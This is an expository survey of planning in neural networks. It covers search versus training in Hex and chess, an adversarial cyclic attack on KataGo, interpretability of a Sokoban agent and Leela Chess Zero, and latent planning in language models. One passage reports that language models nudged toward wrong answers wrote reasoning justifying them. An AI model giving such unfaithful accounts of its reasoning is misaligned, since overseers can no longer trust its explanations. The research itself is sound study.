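Jones also found that computation during training and computation at test time can replace each other according to a simple rule. An agent with less training can match one with more if it searches longer before each move. In the data that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses, the agents always trained with a search of 64 positions per move. Only the amount of search at test time varied, so it accounts for all the differences in their strength.

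The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation at test time to be much "cheaper" than computation during training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves across all the positions it might meet. A planner has the same advantage over a complete table.

Whether to use computation for training or for search depends on how often the agent will act. Suppose extra training takes a million units of computation and saves one unit of search per move. After a million moves, the savings equal the computation used for training. A program that plays millions of games should therefore have the extra training, while one that must solve a few hard problems would do better to search. Using search in place of training also depends on an accurate model. The Hex agents had one because they searched with the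 real rules, whereas extra search with a learned model sometimes lowered MuZero's scores.

### Chess without search

A network can also learn from a chess engine that searches and then play without searching. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and it played strong chess with no explicit search. It predicts an evaluation for each legal move and plays the move with the highest one, so it is a greedy policy of the kind described in the first section.

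Leela Chess Zero, a program trained by the AlphaZero method, is another example. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) let its policy network play on the website Lichess without search. It reached ratings of 2,306, 2,099 and 2,237 in the site's three speed categories, from fastest to slowest, well above the site's average.

These networks show that a program can play chess well without searching when it has to move, but their training data came from search, so they aren't evidence that planning was unnecessary. Stockfish examined many continuations to reach each evaluation that the transformer learned to predict, and Leela's policy network learned from the visit counts of a tree search. Training amortised this planning, which took place earlier and on other positions.

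The networks must have learned something that carries over to new positions. Most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, where a network that had only stored Stockfish's answers would have none to use. What the networks learned might be a large collection of heuristics, or it might include some comparison of continuations inside the network, which the next section examines.

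Testing whether planning was needed would require training a similar network without any search and seeing how well it played. The REINFORCE comparison in Hex comes close, and the network trained without search fell behind, but both networks had begun by imitating a tree search. Training on human games doesn't avoid the problem either, because the people who played them were planning. In any case, when Silver and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games, the copy predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network but played worse when combined with the same search.

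### Which errors can more search repair?

When the policy is wrong but the value estimates are right, search can often correct the error quickly. Sandmann and colleagues studied thousands of chess puzzles in which Leela's policy network chose the wrong move although its inner layers had found the right one. In 97% of them, Leela's value estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the chosen move, so looking one move ahead and comparing the two values would have corrected the error. A full search would also have given the right move almost all of its visits.

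A search can still miss a good move if the network gives it a very low prior. Suppose the search keeps returning to a move with an average value of 0.2, while an untried move starts with a value of 0, and c is again 1. If the untried move has a prior of 1%, its bonus grows large enough for the search to try it after about 580 simulations. If its prior is 0.1%, that takes about 42,000 simulations, far more than the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors of the available moves during self-play so that the search doesn't keep missing such moves and sometimes tries them despite their low priors.

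Wrong value estimates are harder to repair, because the search uses them to judge every line that it doesn't follow to the end of the game. If the network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, it will probably make the same mistake in most of the positions that follow, so averaging a thousand of these estimates doesn't remove the error. The error shows up when a simulation reaches a position in which the loss is obvious, but a single bad result hardly changes the average. If 1,000 simulations of a move gave 0.9 and the next one gives −1, the average falls only to 0.898. It drops much further once good results for the opponent's winning reply lead the search to follow that reply more often, but this requires more simulations, and the number can grow very quickly with the length of the line.

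An opponent can exploit this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a network with tree search. The attacker played poorly by ordinary standards but won with a *cyclic attack*. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group while KataGo continued to evaluate it as safe. More search makes the attack harder because KataGo is more likely to find the capture while it can still save the group, but searching more doesn't correct the mistaken evaluation.

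Retraining the network on such positions is the more direct fix. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested several defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, including training against the attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat the defended programs, mostly with new versions of the cyclic attack.

The AlphaZero cycle can leave such errors uncorrected because it trains on games between copies of the same program. If both sides misjudge ring-shaped groups, neither will try to exploit them, so the games rarely produce an example that would correct the network. Lin (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, reports a similar weakness in a much simpler game, four-in-a-row tic-tac-toe. AlphaZero played the game well but failed 93% of the puzzles. Its learned strategies lacked some features that people use to judge the board, and adding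 an evaluation function based on human play improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 15%. A program can therefore be very strong in positions that arise in its own games but much weaker in positions chosen by someone else.

### Practice and planning depth in people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts in games plan further ahead or simply recognise good moves. Kuperwajs and colleagues review the evidence from chess. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move and found no difference between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger players were better at reconstructing positions from memory. In later experiments, this advantage was larger for legal positions than for scrambled ones, which suggests that experts remember familiar patterns. But making players hurry or count backwards while choosing a move harmed experts' play more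 than novices', as one would expect if experts gain more from search.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied the same question in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is simple to learn but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many to search completely. Their model of how people choose moves scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, searches the most promising continuations first, drops unpromising branches, and sometimes leaves out a feature. They fitted the model to a player's moves to estimate how far ahead the player looked.

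Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. By the last session, they were planning about one move deeper and overlooking fewer features. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and better attention for 46, while slightly worse judgement of features lowered playing strength by about 7. The remaining 15 or so points are unexplained. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning deeper just by taking more time.

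Van Opheusden and colleagues found the same increase in planning depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app. The app users also got better at judging which features mattered, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory participants.

The estimated planning depths, between four and six moves, are less reliable than the finding that depth increases with expertise. Earlier studies and the players' own accounts suggest smaller numbers. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop earlier, the estimates were lower but still increased with expertise. Greater depth also doesn't guarantee better play. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, their estimated planning depth increased, but they played no better, apparently because they overlooked more features.

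AlphaZero-type agents change in some of the same ways. Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, trained such agents on a board game of this kind. The agents' planning depth and the quality of their value estimates both improved with learning, and both improvements helped them play better.

A better stored policy can deepen planning without extra computation. A planner that can examine about 1,000 positions gets three moves ahead if it considers ten moves at each point (10³ = 1,000), but about ten moves ahead if experience lets it consider only the best two (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest another explanation for why human experts plan further ahead. Experts also remembered the relevant features of a position better, so they may evaluate each position faster and have time to look at more.

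Practice seemed to have the opposite effect on the lever-pressing rats, which came to rely on habit. The difference may come from the tasks. A rat meets the same lever every day, so a stored response is soon enough, while a game player keeps meeting new positions, where a stored response is less likely to be right and better intuitions mainly help the player decide what to think about. Players also seem to learn when thinking is worth the time. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million online chess games in which people spent longer on positions where deeper search would improve their move more. This tendency was greater among stronger players.

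## Can a network trained only to choose actions plan internally?

Researchers can't tell from a network's moves alone whether it compares continuations inside its layers or relies on heuristics, so they examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes while choosing a move.

The definition of planning by Bush and colleagues, given in the first section, suggests three signs that a network plans internally. Its activations should contain a course of future actions. That course should change as if the network were checking where it leads, as when the network drops a route that turns out to be blocked. The course should also affect behaviour, so that if researchers alter it, the agent acts on the altered version.

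Predicting an agent's future actions from its activations isn't enough to show that the agent plans internally. Anyone who knows the traveller's table can predict at S that the traveller will go through A to G, even though the traveller has looked up only one entry.

### A puzzle agent with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a single careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on randomly generated puzzles with four boxes. The agent earned rewards for getting boxes onto targets and finishing the puzzle, and received a small penalty for every step. It learned only to choose actions and to estimate the reward still to come. It had no search procedure and never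 had to predict the next state.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update this memory, mostly by combining each square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The network runs through the three layers three times before every move and keeps the memory between moves, so a computation can continue from one move to the next.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new puzzles. A network whose structure copies a planning algorithm solved 56%, and an agent designed to simulate the future with a world model solved 84%. The first agent's performance fell by only 3.5% when puzzles had seven boxes instead of four. When Guez and colleagues made this agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with waiting.

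Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and chose to test for the effects of planning on behaviour instead of a particular mechanism. But complex heuristics might produce the same effects.

The benefit of waiting also changes during training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard puzzles and shrank on medium ones. Perhaps the agent had become good enough at medium puzzles to need no extra time. It had also learned to pause for a few steps on its own.

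### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained a similar agent and looked for its plans with *linear probes*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately, without changing the agent. Each layer of this agent holds 32 numbers, g, for each square of the board. For every possible label k, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights wₖ and adds up the results:

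score(k) = wₖ · g

The label with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Either answer can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could only fill them in after it finished the puzzle.

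The probes predicted both facts much better from the activations than similar probes did from the board, which suggests that they were not simply computing the route themselves. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly improved its predictions, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square in that square's activations.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The agent builds these paths over several passes through its layers. It extends some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once.

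The agent also seems to check its paths. In one puzzle, the decoded plan started with the most obvious route, which was to push a box down a corridor to the central target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind it for the final pushes or to reach another box. The plan then switched to a longer route that worked. In other puzzles, the researchers added or removed walls partway through, and the agent changed its plans to match.

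Bush and colleagues chose these examples, often from puzzles they had designed themselves, so the examples don't show how often the agent catches such mistakes. In a broader test, they made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The plans decoded during these passes matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely. This shows that the agent was settling on what it would do, but not that its plans were getting better. However, such agents solve more puzzles after waiting, which suggests that the plans improved too.

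### Changing the plan

Researchers can also use a probe's weights to alter a plan. Adding wₖ to the activations at a square pushes them towards label k:

new g = g + wₖ

This is an example of *steering*, which means changing a network's activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Bush and colleagues tried it on puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size:

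| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, but the results varied greatly between sets of random weights. The probe weights worked much more reliably, especially in the last layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the agent seems to have changed its behaviour because its plan had changed.

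They also followed the agent through its first 50 million training steps. It began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well, which suggests that these plans produce the benefit.

### How the weights build a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the procedure from the weights of another agent with the same design. They could read this agent's plan without probes. Its memory has 96 *channels*, each with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 *path channels*, which represent future movements of the agent or the boxes.

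Suppose a corridor runs from square 1 on the left to square 5 on the right, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. In simplified form, the network plans the route like this:

1. Weights that recognise boxes and targets raise the "box right" numbers at square 1, where the first push would start, and at square 4, where the last one would.
2. A box pushed right from square 1 arrives at square 2, so another set of weights raises the number at square 2.
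3. A box on square 4 could have come from square 3, so a similar set of weights, working backward, raises the number at square 3. The path is now complete.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the weights in the last two steps *plan extension kernels*. Other kernels continue a path around a corner. These are weaker, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.

Now suppose square 3 is a wall. The network puts a negative number at square 2, because a box there can't go right. The backward kernel then carries the negative number to square 1, which weakens the plan to push right, so another route can replace it. The agent can therefore use the same weights to extend good paths and abandon bad ones.

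The agent also needs a way to choose between routes. At each square, channels for different directions suppress one another. Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle with two equally good routes, one right then down, the other down then right. One route became slightly stronger and quickly shut off the other. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

To test whether the agent relies on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after the researchers multiplied its plan extension kernels by 1.4, which helped it hold on to longer paths.

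The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after a push. But the agent doesn't add up the cost of each route as the planner at S does. Each path grows by only a few squares per pass, so the shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues present the agent as a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. The evidence for the search is strong, and the main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other agents they trained separately. The objective is harder to identify. It seems to be spread across weights that start paths at targets and put negative numbers at obstacles, with no separate score for each finished plan. The researchers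 compare the path channels to a value function, but note that the channels' numbers don't reflect a path's length, although the agent loses some reward with every step.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's policy network can do much less repeated computation than the Sokoban agent. It runs through its 15 layers once per move and keeps no memory of earlier passes. It also learned from the results of tree search, while the Sokoban agent learned only from rewards.

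In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela's network looks ahead to future moves. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't, because simple heuristics are less likely to solve these. In one puzzle, the player sacrifices a knight on g6, the opponent's pawn captures it, and the player's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

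Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test this with *activation patching*:

1. They ran the network on the original position and recorded the probability of the winning move.
2. They ran it on a slightly different position, for example with one piece added or removed, in which the network no longer favoured that move.
3. They ran it on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

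If the probability of the winning move falls sharply, the activations the researchers replaced must have held information that the network needed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, to avoid measuring simple heuristics.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding squares with an obvious reason to matter, such as the one where the first move lands, patching the most important square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

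The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. *Attention heads* pass information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often passed this information from the follow-up square to the square where the first move lands. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

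Other heads link squares that a particular piece can move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the follow-up piece from carrying information out of the follow-up square, to hide what the piece would do there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. A probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network.

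This is good evidence that the network uses information about the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. It is weaker evidence about ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of puzzles in the original set. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. The square of the opponent's reply was also not comparably important, which is odd if the network works through a line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles.

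### Further ahead and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. The square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Probes could find the seventh move, but with low accuracy, which suggests it is close to the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

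How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of squares. The effect was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. It was weak when the opponent replied on a different square and the player captured there. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified seemed to respond to the same patterns early or late in a line, and mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz takes the repeated patterns as evidence of a general mechanism, but they also suggest that the mechanism works much better in some kinds of position than in others, whereas a tree search follows the rules of the game whatever the pattern of squares.

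Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles, the network gave about equal probability to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore seems to represent both follow-ups and use each in its choice.

This comes close to comparing alternatives, but the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises that of the others. The network might predict where each line leads and favour the move with the better result, or it might detect a promising pattern in each line and favour the move with the stronger pattern. The second process would use information about future moves without predicting their results. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning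 from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When a heuristic outweighs look-ahead

A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues studied this with a *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would choose based on its computation up to a given layer. They take the activations after that layer, skip the later layers' contributions, and feed the result to the part of the network that produces move probabilities.

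With this lens, they found the puzzles from the previous section, where a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final layer didn't. They selected 8,648 difficult ones, using criteria much like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could recognise the rest of the solution at that point. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captured a piece nor gave check.

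Its look-ahead still seemed to work. Patching the follow-up square had a large effect, as in the puzzles the network solved, and probes predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues blocked the connection from the follow-up square to the first move's square, the probability fell to 1.0%. So the look-ahead had made the winning move more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it.

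Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play that grows stronger in the late layers. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, as measured by an older version of Stockfish. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

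The result supports their explanation, but steering also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which means it did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Winning moves in these puzzles are often aggressive, so making the network more aggressive should help whether or not it has looked ahead.

A middle layer may also have preferred the winning move simply because early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues checked puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and where the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Blocking only the connection from the follow-up square removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of them. In these puzzles, the move's first place depended on look-ahead. In the others, the network may have used other connections, or an aggressive heuristic may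 have been enough.

Training on these puzzles would have favoured the solution over the safer move because, as the previous section noted, tree search gives the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. Positions like these most likely never came up in training. Although the last layer spoils many of the solutions, it makes the network much stronger in ordinary positions. In a tournament between versions of the network, the full network had a rating of 2,268, while the version without the last layer's contribution had a rating of only 1,670.

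Leela's usual tree search can solve many of the forgotten puzzles, but it takes longer than it would using move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. A network that acts without external search can't correct its mistakes this way.

In Leela's network, look-ahead and heuristics both contribute to the same set of move probabilities, and whichever contributes more decides the move. So finding look-ahead inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do, and a wrong move doesn't show that look-ahead was missing.

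### How general are the learned procedures?

The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn to plan without a built-in search procedure or training to predict the next state. Its plans meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, and the competition between routes is a real comparison of alternatives. The agent can also plan for new arrangements of walls and boxes, which a table of familiar puzzles couldn't do.

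But its design suits the game well. Its memory is laid out like the board, and its layers pass information between neighbouring squares, just as a box moves from one square to the next. When Guez and colleagues replaced these layers with ordinary recurrent ones without this layout, the agent solved only 74% of the puzzles. Bush and colleagues found further evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without a recurrent memory and in an agent that plays Mini Pacman, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

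The rules of Sokoban are also built into the learned procedure. If boxes slid until they hit a wall, kernels that extend a path by one square at a time would predict the wrong results, and the agent would probably need more training. A planner with a separate world model could keep the same search and change only the rule for how boxes move.

A learned planner may also search less thoroughly than a handcrafted one. A larger version of the agent solved 80% of the hardest Sokoban puzzles in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller version solved 94% in 10 hours.

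## Do language models plan or recall?

Like Leela's policy network, a language model runs through a fixed number of layers each time it chooses an output, which is a *token* (a word or part of a word). The model adds the token to the text and runs again to choose the next one. A language model has more places to plan than a chess network because it can read the text it has written and other programs can call it.

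Suppose somebody gives a model the five roads from the first section and asks for the cheapest way from S to G:

- The model may answer "go to A" at once. If it compared the two routes, it did so inside its layers. Researchers call this *latent planning*.
- It may first write "through A, 1 + 1 = 2; through B, 2 + 2 = 4". The comparison then takes place in written reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*.
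- A separate program may ask the model to suggest roads, keep a list of unfinished routes and add up the costs itself. The program then does the searching, and the model guides it, much as AlphaGo's policy network guides its tree search.

The model might also recall its answer. This network could have been in its training data, or the model could apply a familiar rule such as "take the cheapest road first", which also leads to A. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

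### What written reasoning adds

Within one pass, a layer can use only results from lower layers, at the current token or at earlier ones. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers of consecutive computation before producing the first token of its answer. Each token it writes extends this computation, because the final layer's result becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the computation can be up to 60,000 layers long.

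Written reasoning is computation at decision time, and a model can do more of it on a hard problem without any change to its weights. The text also stores partial results, such as the length of a route or a dead end the model has found. However, only the chosen token passes from the top of the network back to the bottom, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits. A long calculation has to go through this step many times.

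*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which spends the same time on every token can't reason in a principled way on its own. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a single pass can solve large search problems, but it doesn't rule out short plans within a pass, like the look-ahead in Leela's network. It is also much weaker for a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering.

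A model's written reasoning need not contain the computation that produced its answer. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The suggested answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model stated that answer.

### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

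To find out, the researchers broke the model's activations down into *features*, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. According to Maar and colleagues, features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Injecting features for "green" could make the line end in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

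According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), such injections worked in 70% of 25 poems, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it, and later studies used open models.

### Planning forward and backward

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for latent planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, after at least one other token. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the planned word.

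Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin may be active from the start and cause the model to write "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it has planned forward but not backward. As with the Sokoban agent, being able to predict later outputs from the activations isn't enough to meet either condition.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the conditions with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "a" or "an" before "accountant", so choosing the right article requires some information about the noun. They used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (learned weights). The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

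The models' features for "accountant" activated other features that favoured "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched the "accountant" features off, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied these features by five in sentences the models had got wrong, the models chose "an" much more often. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, so the plan matters mainly when the model has to depart from its usual choice of "a".

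A smaller model may also work out the answer but fail to choose earlier words that fit it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained but still produced text like "are 1 dog".

These plans reach only a word or two ahead. To test longer planning, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made it switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the words in the original second line did. The model seems to write most of the line with little planning and use the first line's rhyme sound only near the end. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active slightly earlier, such as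 one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues found more backward planning. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a steering vector:

v = 1.5 × (average activations for first lines rhyming with "pain" − average activations for first lines rhyming with "sick")

Adding the steering vector v at a single token near the end of the first line changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it. One model ended a second line with "enduring every trick" before steering, but was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain" afterward.

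Next, they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. All 23 models supplied a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have contained information about the rhyme.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's words could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model, which could have hidden a small contribution from the second line's words. A model that prepares for the rhyme only over the last few words of the line would pass the gap-filling test without planning the whole line.

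Another difficulty with steering at the last word of the first line is that the model may store no plan there and simply look back at that word for the rhyme. Changing the word's activations would then change the rhyme it finds. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared this word with the line break that follows it. In the larger models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B reliably switched, using the other poem's rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, although they did when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word.

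So most of these models carry information about the rhyme at the line break without using it. Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their steering experiments, where all the models responded to steering at the last word but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break. The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from five pairs of poems, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

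### Early commitment in small models

Jacopin studied two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma had to finish "And found a hidden passage" with a rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that sound and injected one for "around" at each token of the prompt in turn. Injecting it at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, while injecting it at any other token left the probability near zero.

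Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the result in Haiku, but corrected the claim in July 2026. These models are sensitive to changes at the end of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, but not to changes at the line break. Because the model has no words left to write before the rhyme, this test can't show either forward or backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define them. It shows that a strong feature for a word makes the model write that word next.

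The models also commit early. Once the middle layers of Gemma had selected a word, injecting a contradictory feature into later layers didn't change the output, even at twice the original strength. Jacopin calls this early commitment *prolepsis* and reports the same pattern when Llama recalls facts. Replacing information about a fact's subject in the first four layers changed 22.5% of the answers, while doing so in the last four changed none of 596. Early commitment occurs in both planning and recall, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

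In these studies, the evidence for latent planning is strongest for single words that the model prepares to write. The Sokoban agent does more, extending several routes, dropping the blocked ones and letting the rest compete. Haiku's switch from "rabbit" to "habit" suggests it had an alternative ready, but none of the rhyme experiments shows a model predicting how each possible line would turn out and choosing the better one.

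### Blocks with disguised names

A complete written plan is easier to test, because a program can check whether it reaches the goal. PlanBench, a benchmark by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, includes 600 planning problems with three to five toy blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules and problems but disguises the names of the actions and objects. The new names don't affect a classical planner, which uses only the rules, but a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks should do much worse.

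Early language models solved at most a few per cent of the disguised problems. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes long reasoning before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On 200 problems about delivering packages, it solved 94% of the ordinary version and 52% of a disguised version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports lower scores for o1-preview, which solved 247 of the 600 disguised problems, and 224 when the names were random. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took well over a minute per problem.

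The model clearly depended on the names. That doesn't prove it was recalling solutions, since familiar names also make the rules easier to keep track of. People would probably make more mistakes on the disguised version too.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

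Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer more directly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and gave both the same total number of tokens. The direct models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

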